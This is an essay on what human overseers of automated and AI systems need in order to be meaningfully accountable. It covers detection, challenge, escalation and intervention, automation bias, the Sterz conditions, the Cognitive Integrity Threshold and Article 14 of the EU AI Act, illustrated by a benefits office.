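# Procedural and substantive accountability for automated systems: the minimum human ability to detect, challenge and intervene

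## What accountability requires of the people who oversee machines

Laws and company policies often make a person answerable for what an automated system does, whether it calculates benefits, flies a plane or suggests diagnoses. This person, here called an overseer, is usually an employee whose job includes monitoring the system and intervening to reduce harm. Scholars of law, public administration and engineering psychology disagree about how much overseers must be able to do before it makes sense to hold them accountable, and about whether a single person should be expected to have that ability at all.

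Suppose a city's benefits office uses a program to calculate housing payments. An officer must approve every result before the letter goes out, and the office's rules name her as the person responsible. Her screen shows only a name, an amount and a button. For people who are paid every two weeks, the program treats two weeks' wages as one week's, so it doubles their income and pays them too little. The officer cannot spot the error because she cannot see the wages, and with 400 results in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. She approves them all. When a family that has fallen behind on its rent complains months later, the file contains her name and the date and time of approval, which is everything the rules require.

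### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These must be possible but need not occur, and they range from a fine to bad publicity. Openness alone does not qualify as accountability, because an office can publish its approval log without having to answer anyone's questions about it.

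In the benefits office, the information is available, but the debate ends almost at once. If an auditor asks why the amount was right, the officer can answer only that the program produced it. She can still face consequences. This is accountability by Bovens's definition, because he separated whether such a relation exists from whether it does any good. He offered three criteria for judging the good it does: whether the arrangement helps citizens control those in office, curbs abuse of power, and helps an organisation learn. Reprimanding the officer would do badly on learning, since nobody would find out about the wages.

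When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to determine whom to hold accountable, which Bovens discussed as the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the official at the top, any member of the group, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. He thought the proportionate approach was the most morally adequate because it judges people by what they did rather than by their formal position. Naming a reviewer in advance also makes an individual accountable, but on the basis of her position rather than her contribution.

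Lechterman (2021) explains in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* why two people can disagree about whether the same office is accountable. The word can concern harm and blame, whoever the injured party is, or it can describe a relation of delegation, in which an employee reports to an employer on the terms they agreed. The officer who pressed the button as instructed may be fully accountable to her manager while nobody is accountable to the family.

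### Procedure and substance

Accountability is procedural when the steps the rules require exist and leave a record, such as a named reviewer, a sign-off or a log, whether or not those steps can change the outcome. It is substantive when the people who answer for an outcome had the knowledge, power and time to change it. The benefits office has all the required steps and records, but the people who answer for its decisions have none of the knowledge, power or time they would need to change them.

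An organisation can end up with procedural accountability but not substantive accountability in several ways. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) mentions recommendations that take effect by default, approvers who lack the capacity to question them, and records that show who signed but not why. Extensive documentation can even hide where authority lies. Erpenbach (2026), who writes on governance and decision structures, describes a slower route in which a system passes a review for one purpose, then keeps its approval and paperwork while its actual operation changes. The social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, thinks policymakers tend to mistake the presence of a human for human judgement, and warns of "procedural theater".

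The defenders of procedure have a point. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) calls replacing substance with procedure a reasonable response to government that had become too complex for its overseers to follow, though it also argues that AI could now help restore their understanding. Lechterman holds that formal mechanisms can expose and discourage egregious wrongdoing even where people disagree about the right standards. The benefits office needs its log to know which payments to recalculate, but the log is no substitute for being able to notice that they need recalculating.

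Substantive accountability does not require an overseer to understand everything about a system. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* argues that executives should not have to reconstruct every operation of a model, because doing so is neither feasible nor necessarily informative. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) calls for understanding suited to a person's responsibility, together with access to evidence, authority to decide and opportunities to respond. The officer therefore needs to see the wages but does not need to read the program's code.

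### The four abilities

Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, challenge outputs, recognise when to escalate, and intervene before irreversible harm occurs. Someone who has one of these abilities may still lack the next.

Detecting anomalies means noticing that an output is wrong, or that the system has started to behave in a way it should not. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) calls the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, breaks this ability into three steps: the relevant cue has to be available in time, the overseer has to pick it out from everything else on the screen, and she has to interpret it correctly. An officer with this ability who sees a part-time cleaner's wages beside the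 payment thinks that the amount looks low, while an officer without it finds the number plausible. Some errors emerge only over hundreds of cases, none of which looks odd alone, so even the most attentive reader of individual files will miss them.

To challenge an output, an overseer independently examines the evidence, asks how the system reached its result, and, if the answer is unsound, overrides the result with a human decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that all accountability rests on this, since overseers have to be able to evaluate independently what they oversee, and that the condition weakens as systems become more capable than the people in charge of them. In the benefits office, an officer who can challenge a result opens the calculation, redoes it, and enters the correct amount with a reason. Another officer may have the same suspicion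 but be unable to act on it because she cannot open the calculation or her manager trusts the program over her. Overseers also need to know when to leave an output alone, since overriding correct results introduces new errors.

Escalation means passing a case or a warning to someone with more authority or expertise, or halting the process until they decide. Recognising when to escalate is a separate skill from spotting the error. Suppose the officer has corrected three fortnightly wages by hand. Unless she sees a pattern and reports it to the team that maintains the program, she will go on correcting only the cases she happens to catch, and every other family in the same position will get too little. She may also have no rule about what is serious enough to report, or no one to report it to. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, the person watching individual outputs flags problems to the people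 who can redesign or retrain the system.

The remaining ability, intervening before irreversible harm, depends on timing as much as on the person. A hold on the letters works if the officer can place it before they go out. A correction two months later still repairs an underpayment, because the office can pay the arrears, but it does not give an evicted family its home back. The deadline for intervening therefore depends on when the harm becomes irreversible, not on the office's schedule. Some processes leave no time for a person to intervene. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that when a failure unfolds within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

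### Information, time, authority and willingness

All four abilities depend on conditions that the overseer seldom controls, and several scholars have proposed a minimum set of these conditions. Besides the information already discussed, overseers need time. For approvals in general, *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) compares G, the rate at which decisions that need approval arrive, with H, the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. Review can be real as long as G is no larger than H. As G passes H, the attention available for each decision shrinks, and when G is far larger, approval remains a formal requirement but rests on proxy signals. If a proper check of a housing payment takes ten minutes, the officer's H is 48 per eight-hour day, while her G is 400. The office would need nine officers to check every payment properly, so one officer could not keep up by being more diligent.

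Authority depends on what overseers are permitted to do and on what happens to them when they do it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, points out that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Willingness is the easiest condition to forget, because an organisation can meet the other three and still undermine them by setting a performance target. An officer appraised on how many cases she closes, for example, has a reason not to look closely at them. The EDPS speaks of "fitting intentions", meaning that the overseer must be trying to reduce the risk to the people affected, and her employer must want that too.

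### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

Oversight can take place at different moments. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists the common labels: human in the loop, on the loop and in command. Roughly, a person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, a person on the loop watches a running process and steps in when something goes wrong, and a person in command decides whether and how to use the system. People can also review the system's decisions afterwards, through audits, appeals or accident reports.

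Approval of each decision is the mode of oversight most easily weakened by excess volume, though it looks the strictest because nothing happens without a signature. Manheim and Homewood note that some systems include a human only to check a box and are not designed to let that person's judgement count. Monitoring involves fewer decisions, but the person must be constantly ready to act and have a way to stop the process. The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because the operator can still intervene before an output takes effect.

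Review afterwards cannot undo the harm in the case under review unless an appeal arrives while that harm is still reversible, but it can find errors that the other modes miss. If the officer stopped approving all 400 payments and instead properly checked a random sample of 48, with the wages in view, she would have about a 91 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^48) of catching on the first day an error that affects one payment in twenty. Most of that day's wrong payments would still go through, but she would learn that the program is broken. Gaube and colleagues argue for several layers of oversight for this reason, with some people checking single outputs, others monitoring the system's behaviour over days or weeks, and others enforcing legal and contractual duties.

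### Automation bias, deskilling and Bainbridge's ironies

Even an overseer with good information and enough time may stop using them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Following a system that is nearly always right is often a sensible habit, but it fails only in the cases the overseer is there to catch. The EDPS concludes that when a person accepts an output because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Spatola reports from his own research that people came to rely more over time on tools that gave direct answers than on tools that supported their deliberation, and that this reliance later made them worse at noticing even obvious errors.

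Deskilling happens when people lose a skill because a machine now does the work that kept them in practice. A deskilled officer who checks a payment can no longer tell whether it is right, whereas an officer with automation bias could tell but does not check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that people who learn a job with the machine already in place may never acquire the skill.

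Bainbridge's paper, which draws on other people's laboratory and industrial studies of process plants and flight decks, argues that these problems are connected. Designers automate what they know how to automate, she observed, and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice again, and he takes over when something unusual is wrong and the task demands more skill than normal. His knowledge also fades, because people more easily recall what they use often. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant, which operators who ran processes by hand would come in a quarter to half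 an hour early to acquire.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when they fail. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, she argued that if engineers use a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a task, the person who must decide which of the computer's decisions are acceptable has "an impossible task".

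Better machines do not remove the problem and may make it worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that errors become rarer as accuracy improves, and that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so verifying a system's output can take more effort as the system improves. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that was unrealistic, practice on a simulator. She recognized the limits of both. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. The first generation of monitors were also former manual operators who relied on skills their successors would not have. The most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, might therefore need the greatest investment in training.

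## Two proposals for a minimum: four conditions and a threshold of understanding

Bainbridge explained why overseers lose the skills they need, but she did not say how much skill is enough. Two later papers propose a minimum. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions that every effective overseer must meet. *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the level of understanding below which a person can still approve outputs but can no longer oversee them.

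### Causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they derive four conditions from it. A person can reliably reduce a risk only if some action open to her would avert it, she knows that the risk exists and which action would help, she is able to carry out that action, and she wants to.

Causal power is "the power to establish a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world, which means the overseer must be able to change the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that a reviewer can disregard a ranking and report the problem to the provider. Options that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or an objection that nobody will consider, do not count. An option that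 works counts even if it is unattractive, such as halting a production line when doing so is expensive.

Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation she has to decide on. She needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Her knowledge can have gaps as long as she knows enough to achieve her objectives. The benefits officer who cannot see the wages on which a housing payment is based fails this condition, however well she knows the housing rules.

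Self-control means that the overseer can choose any course of action open to her and follow it through. She may lack it if she is drunk, severely short of sleep, or doing a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, so self-control depends on the employer as well as on character. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline marks. Some also liked sticking to answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which may keep them motivated but won't necessarily find the errors.

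An overseer with fitting intentions tries to reduce risks while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others. The EDPS also asks for such intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the counterexample of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A more ordinary case is a hiring manager who must also watch for unfairness in the software that ranks candidates. If she can correct it only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper, her duty to be fair conflicts with her duty to invite the best candidates.

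### Are the four conditions necessary and sufficient?

Sterz and colleagues claim that each of the four conditions is necessary for an overseer to be effective, and that together they are sufficient.

It is easier to defend the claim that the four conditions are necessary than the claim that they are sufficient. Without causal power, an overseer can only watch the harm happen. Without epistemic access, she might prevent an occasional error by overriding outputs at random, but she would not do so reliably. The need for self-control is less clear, because a worker who sees a robot about to injure a colleague may hit the stop button by reflex. Sterz and colleagues regard this as a real decision made in a split second, but they concede that anyone who sees it as only a reflex would have to loosen the definition, from what the overseer can decide to what she could decide. Fitting intentions concern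 what the overseer is trying to do, whatever her motive. An officer who checks payments properly but cares only about her wages is therefore not a counterexample, since she meets the condition if she tries to catch errors in order to keep her job.

Whether the four conditions are sufficient depends on how one reads their definitions. The overseer needs a "sufficient" causal connection and "sufficient" knowledge, and knowledge is sufficient when it lets her achieve her objectives. If her objective is to reduce risk, then almost by definition someone with enough power, knowledge, self-control and will can reduce it. On this reading, the conditions are useful for finding out why oversight failed, but not for predicting whether a particular officer will succeed. If an employer instead fixes the amounts in advance, say an override button and a two-day course, the claim that they are sufficient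 is empirical and may be false.

Others define effective oversight by its results. Gaube and colleagues judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and the EDPS by whether human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. An organisation can apply either definition by comparing outcomes with and without the reviewer. That comparison will not show what to fix if oversight falls short, but checking the four conditions might.

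How much of each condition is enough remains open. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and use "effective" to mean effective enough for the context, but they leave others to decide how much that is. A wider group discussed the same four factors at a seminar in 2025. Its report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records the view that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement. For example, someone has to decide how many wrong housing payments are tolerable before anyone can say how much the officer must know. The number of conditions is not fixed either, since one talk at the seminar presented power and control as a single condition.

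### Responsibility, with and without good intentions

Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, since most philosophical accounts of responsibility require a causal connection to the event, knowledge of the situation and a certain autonomy. They therefore equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The racist admissions overseer is responsible for the applicants she keeps out, because she knew what she was doing and chose to do it, but her intentions make her useless as a safeguard. The benefits officer means well but cannot see the wages, so on this account she is neither an effective overseer nor responsible for the wrong payments she approves. The manager who chose her screen may well be responsible for them, since the definition lets several people be responsible for the same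 thing.

Overseers' own sense of responsibility follows a similar pattern. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI support system left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable. People with one selectable action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, and felt that they knew less and had less causal influence, but they decided faster and more accurately. Neither accuracy nor felt responsibility differed significantly among the other three groups.

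All participants could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because rejection only seemed to make a difference and could not save the drone. The gain in accuracy depended on a support system that always kept the right action available when there was one, which real systems will not manage. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. Still, the result challenges the expectation that oversight will deliver both safety and a responsible person, because safety in this task improved only when participants no longer had a meaningful choice.

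Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, who helped develop the four conditions, have since worked on a kind of responsibility that requires less. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, consider a research leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence, taking many actions every hour. When the agent exposes a confidential draft, she has not seen the message and could not have foreseen it from the agent's earlier behaviour, so she seems to lack the knowledge that the 2024 definition required for responsibility. Baum and colleagues hold that she is still answerable. The people affected may demand her reasons, and she owes them a reply even if she did nothing wrong. She becomes open to blame only if she can neither justify what happened nor admit a shortcoming and offer an excuse.

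The main question is what counts as an opportunity to act. The philosopher David Shoemaker ties answerability to having a chance, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against one's conduct. Baum and colleagues reply that an earlier chance to take precautions is enough. The research leader had that earlier chance because she set the agent's rules and reviewed its record, but the benefits officer did not, because other people chose her screen and her quota. Accountability in Bovens's sense is closer to answerability than to blame, so an auditor can reasonably question an overseer who lacked causal power or knowledge. The auditor may learn a good deal from her reply, though punishing her would be much harder to justify.

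### Monitoring as signal detection

Besides their three steps of detection, Gaube and colleagues name two preconditions for intervention. The first, oversight capability, covers the overseer's authority, expertise, willingness, understanding of the situation, and coordination with anyone who shares the task. The second, intervention feasibility, covers whether the action is available at that moment, whether it addresses the risk, and how much effort, money and disruption it would involve. A radiologist may have the authority to suspend a faulty scanning tool and still hesitate if doing so would delay every patient in the queue.

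An overseer rarely knows for certain that an output is wrong. She collects evidence until she has enough to act, which is why Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how much evidence she wants before she objects. Two overseers with the same sensitivity can have very different records if one of them objects more readily. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this distinction to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs.

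Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200, or 2 per cent, are wrong. A reviewer catches 70 per cent of the wrong decisions and mistakenly objects to 5 per cent of the 9,800 right ones. She catches 140 errors, misses 60 and makes 490 mistaken objections. Only 140 of her 630 objections, or 22 per cent, are correct. This share is low even though she is careful, because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a small rate of mistaken objections still produces a large number of them.

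These figures would discourage most people from challenging the system. Nearly four in five of the reviewer's objections turn out to be mistaken, and each one takes up somebody's time. The 60 errors she missed may never be discovered, so she hears far more about objecting too often than about objecting too seldom. Paperwork can add to the pressure. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who must file a report after each override may not override at all if she doubts she could explain herself well. They list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, including training, exhaustion and time pressure. Accountability is the only one they expect to do both, since having to explain oneself can encourage care as well as deter objections. They base these expectations on reasoning and call for more research to test how the factors work.

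The reviewer can raise the share of her objections that are correct by demanding more evidence before she objects. Suppose her sensitivity stays the same, but she becomes cautious enough to object to only 1 per cent of right decisions. Under the standard signal detection model, which assumes that the evidence for right and for wrong outputs follows two normal distributions of equal spread, she will then catch about 44 per cent of the wrong ones. She catches 88 errors and makes 98 mistaken objections, so almost half of her objections are now correct, but 112 errors get through, up from 60. To catch more errors and make fewer mistaken objections at the same time, she needs greater sensitivity, for example from a screen that shows her the wages.

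Errors are eleven times as common among the decisions the reviewer objects to (22 per cent) as among all decisions (2 per cent). A colleague who rechecks those 630 cases properly can find 140 of the 200 errors. But if the employer let every objection replace the system's output without a second check, and each of the 490 mistaken objections turned a right decision into a wrong one, there would be 550 wrong decisions after the review, compared with 200 without any review. Even if this reviewer has causal power, self-control and good intentions, whether her knowledge is "sufficient" depends partly on what the organisation does with her objections.

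The reviewer's task becomes harder as the system becomes more accurate. If only 0.2 per cent of the decisions are wrong, the same reviewer catches 14 errors and makes 499 mistaken objections, so fewer than 3 per cent of her objections are correct.

### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

The reviewer in that illustration keeps the same sensitivity throughout, whereas Lin and colleagues are concerned with people whose ability to judge outputs declines because they use AI every day. They describe a widening gap between what a person can produce with AI and what she understands. An expert who works out a solution has to decide which assumptions matter, notice missing evidence and think through what could fail. If the AI system gives her a finished answer, she only has to judge whether it looks plausible. She may stop checking once it sounds right, and she no longer goes through the intermediate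 steps where she used to test her reasoning. Her loss of understanding goes unnoticed as long as the answers are good.

The Cognitive Integrity Threshold is the minimum task-relevant understanding that a person in a given role must retain for oversight to remain meaningful. It consists of three capacities:

- **Verification** is the capacity to test an output beyond its surface plausibility, by finding contradictions or steps that the evidence does not support.
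- **Reconstruction** is the capacity to rebuild the reasoning behind a result under time pressure and without an automated summary, including its assumptions and trade-offs.
- **Boundary awareness** is the capacity to recognise when a task should not proceed, because evidence is missing or the uncertainty is too great, and to escalate it.

An officer in the benefits office uses verification when she notices that a part-time cleaner's recorded income does not fit the hours on the cleaner's payslip. She uses reconstruction when she recalculates the payment and traces the mistake to the fortnightly wages. She uses boundary awareness when she holds a case with no payslip, even though the program has produced an amount.

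Lin and colleagues argue that strength in one capacity cannot make up for a lack of another. An overseer meets the threshold only if V ≥ v, R ≥ r and B ≥ b, where V, R and B are her three capacities and v, r and b are the minimums her role requires. An average score would hide a shortfall in one capacity. An officer who is excellent at recalculating payments but never recognises missing evidence will produce a precise answer from an incomplete file. An officer who holds every doubtful case but cannot verify anything will still send out decisions with plausible errors, because she will not doubt them.

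The rule is probably too strict in one respect. An officer who knows that she cannot reconstruct a calculation can pass it to a colleague who can, so her boundary awareness partly makes up for what she lacks. The capacities also overlap, since Lin and colleagues say that someone who cannot regenerate the reasoning loses the ability to verify its intent. The rule is most convincing for a person who must act alone and immediately. For a team, it matters more that someone available has each capacity and that the others know when to ask them.

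### Sudden collapse or gradual decline

A more ambitious claim is that as an overseer's understanding declines, oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of weakening gradually. On this account, AI assistance makes up for missing knowledge in routine cases, so performance looks stable. When an anomaly occurs, the overseer has to work out which assumption failed and which constraint matters most. If she can no longer do this in the time available, she cannot regain control, even though her daily work had shown no sign of a problem.

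A deadline can turn a gradual loss of skill into a sudden failure. Suppose an officer has ten minutes to find an error before the letters go out. She needs eight minutes when she is in practice, but twelve after a year of approving results. She takes only 50 per cent longer, but she can no longer find the error in time. Other errors may allow her half an hour, and she would still catch those. Across many errors with different deadlines, her performance might therefore decline gradually even though each failure is abrupt. Lin and colleagues' argument better supports the claim that a loss of skill is discovered suddenly than the claim that the loss itself is sudden.

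Only measurements could settle this, and the paper proposing the threshold is a position paper that measures none. Its graph of understanding falling below a critical line illustrates the idea and plots no data. Its research agenda still calls for definitions of the understanding that oversight requires and for studies of which abilities decline under which kinds of automation. Some evidence, including a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, supports the underlying worry about skill loss, but skill loss alone does not show when oversight fails.

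### Tests without assistance

To apply the threshold, an organisation has to specify what the person in a role must still understand, how to check it and what failure would look like. Lin and colleagues want the checks done without real-time AI assistance, because the checks are meant to show whether someone can still reason when that assistance is absent, late or in dispute. In the tests they suggest, software engineers would diagnose bugs planted in a program or trace the causes of a past incident. Doctors would review patient charts containing deliberate errors and list the possible diagnoses without an automated summary. Students would solve unfamiliar problems unaided and correct their own mistakes. An engineering team has fallen below the threshold if its only response to a bug is to hand it back to the AI, and a doctor has fallen below it if she cannot contest a flawed recommendation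 in time.

The benefits office could test the officer by giving her ten files to check by hand, two of them with planted errors. The test would be cheap and would show whether she could still recognise the fortnightly wage error with the wages in front of her, but not whether she looks for such errors on a normal day, when she isn't expecting a test. Lin and colleagues accept this distinction, since they separate the capacity to oversee from automation bias. An organisation would therefore also need to plant errors in ordinary work and compare the results.

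The threshold is supposed to require less than full manual skill. Programmers need not memorise syntax, but they must be able to reason about what a program has to guarantee and how it might fail. The distinction is harder to make in medicine. Lin and colleagues say that doctors need not be able to diagnose patients without AI, yet their tests require doctors to list possible diagnoses without it, which is a large part of diagnosis.

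They also reply to several objections. One is that more capable AI will make human understanding unnecessary. They answer, much as Bainbridge did, that rarer failures leave people less prepared for those that remain. This is true, but it doesn't show that a human reviewer is always worth keeping. As the reviewer's figures show, someone who objects to many correct decisions can add more errors than she removes, and this becomes more likely as the system improves. The reply is stronger where a rare failure would be catastrophic, or where people can check a suspicion before acting on it.

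Another objection is that explanations from the system solve the problem. Lin and colleagues answer that being able to read a rationale is different from being able to regenerate it under pressure. They also reject the suggestion that training and professionalism are enough, arguing that even professionals lose the capacity if their work suppresses active reasoning and rewards speed. Critics may also say that the threshold would slow everything down. Lin and colleagues reply that light measures often suffice, such as having users state their assumptions before they see an output, especially if the system reserves such prompts for new, uncertain or high-stakes cases. But they recognise that people under pressure will type something formulaic to satisfy a prompt, or bypass prompts if there are too many. Finally, they respond to the charge that the threshold is too abstract by saying that this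 is deliberate, so that each field can fill in the details. That is fair for a framework, but until someone sets a pass mark, an employer cannot know whether an officer meets the threshold.

### Three accounts and four abilities

The accounts overlap considerably, although they divide the subject differently. They correspond to the four abilities roughly as follows:

| Ability | Sterz and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
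|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies | Epistemic access; self-control, to stay attentive | Verification | Information is available, and the overseer notices and interprets it |
| Challenging outputs | Epistemic access; causal power to override; fitting intentions | Verification and reconstruction | Correct interpretation; authority, expertise and willingness |
| Recognising when to escalate | Epistemic access, including knowledge of the available options; fitting intentions | Boundary awareness | Correct interpretation; coordination with other overseers |
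| Intervening before irreversible harm | Causal power; self-control, to follow through | Reconstruction under time pressure | Oversight capability and intervention feasibility |

The most important difference is that Lin and colleagues' three capacities describe only what an overseer understands, and leave her authority, time and incentives to the organisation around her. She could pass every test they propose and still have no power to stop a wrong decision. Sterz and colleagues make power and willingness part of the definition, but say less about how an overseer keeps her knowledge over years of working with a machine. Only boundary awareness corresponds closely to recognising when to escalate. The other two accounts spread that ability over several conditions, so an organisation that used either as a checklist could easily overlook it.

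Another illustration shows how much the weakest ability matters. Suppose that stopping an error takes all four abilities in turn, and that each succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the one before it did. The overseer then stops about 41 per cent of errors (0.8⁴). Perfect detection would raise the figure only to 51 per cent, and losing any one ability would reduce it to zero. To stop 80 per cent of errors, the overseer would need a success rate of almost 95 per cent at every step. Some errors need no escalation, so they are more likely to be stopped.

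A second overseer with the same abilities would raise the total from 41 to about 65 per cent if the two failed independently, but often they will not. Two officers with the same screen will both miss the wages, and each may rely on the other to look. Gaube and colleagues found this kind of risk when they tried out their framework on a hiring process with two designated overseers, and concluded that the process needed clearer roles.

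### Accountability and control

Lin and colleagues hold that "accountability must track controllability" when an overseer falls below the threshold and her employer cannot bring her back above it. A person's responsibility should be proportional to her ability to verify outputs and intervene. When the design of a job prevents both, accountability should move to the people who designed it. The organisation can then redesign the interaction (for instance, by automating less of the task), narrow the overseer's role, add a second review, or give responsibility to a team with the necessary abilities.

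The rule fits the view that responsibility requires power and knowledge, but it faces a difficulty when an overseer has contributed to her own loss of skill. Lin and colleagues attribute this loss mainly to how organisations design work and what they reward. That seems right for an officer who must approve 400 payments a day, but less so for one who had paid time for practice and never used it. Baum and colleagues rely on the idea of an earlier opportunity, which helps to separate the two cases. The officer who skipped the practice had a chance to take precautions and should have to explain why she did not, even if she could no longer have caught the error on the day.

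Overseers still have duties under the rule. They should verify, question and escalate as far as the job allows, and report when they must answer for more than they can check. An officer might tell her manager that she can properly check 48 payments a day, not the 400 in her quota. If the manager keeps the quota anyway, he must answer for the errors she had no time to find.

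## The EU AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to do

Neither of the two proposals is binding, but the European Union has put a list of abilities into law in Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for "high-risk" AI systems start only in December 2027. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or deciding on public benefits (Annex III), or because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or helps keep one safe (Annex I). Article 14 lists what the overseers of these systems must be able to do, and Article 26 requires organisations to assign suitable people to the job.

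An organisation cannot avoid these duties by having a person approve every output. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. By contrast, human involvement can determine whether Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies.

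Article 14 treats oversight as a way to reduce risk, as Sterz and colleagues do, and focuses on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight should deal in particular with risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which range from risk management and data governance to accuracy and cybersecurity. Overseers therefore have to deal with the errors that engineers could not remove, much like the operators Bainbridge described.

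### The five items of Article 14

The duties in Article 14 fall mainly on the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market. The deployer is the body that uses the system. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers can do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

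Under item (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including detecting and addressing anomalies. Suppose the benefits office replaces its program with a high-risk AI model. The provider could warn in the manual that the model tends to misread fortnightly wages, and have the system display the wages beside each payment. But the provider can only warn of weaknesses it has found. The EDPS also cautions against assuming that a system will hand over control in an unusual case, since many systems cannot reliably recognise one. The EDPS would like a welfare system to alert an officer when, for example, income records conflict with the income a claimant declared.

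Under item (b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requires less than the other items, because an officer can know that people rely too much on machines and still do so herself. A provider might try to satisfy it with a warning on the login screen. The EDPS suggests going further by showing overseers real failures during training, which research has found can reduce the bias, and by having them record their own judgement before they see the system's, where time allows.

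Under item (c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. The obvious tool is an explanation beside each result, but explanations can make oversight worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easy-to-understand explanation. In *Better together?*, an analysis of the Act, legal scholars Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out that people often treat an explanation as a sign of the system's competence without engaging with the explanation's content. They criticise the Act for considering only the benefits of transparency.

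Item (d) corresponds to challenging outputs. Overseers must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A screen with only an approval button would not meet this requirement. The wording does not require an independent check of the evidence before an override, although items (a) and (c) should give overseers some basis for one.

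Under item (e), overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it through a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The safe state matters because stopping can do harm. If the benefits officer stops the model the day before payments are due, families may receive nothing, so the provider might design the system to repeat last month's payments until someone has found the fault. The item sets no deadline for halting the system. A stop button that works only after the letters have gone out should not be enough, since Article 14 requires effective oversight and aims to prevent harm, but the text leaves that to interpretation.

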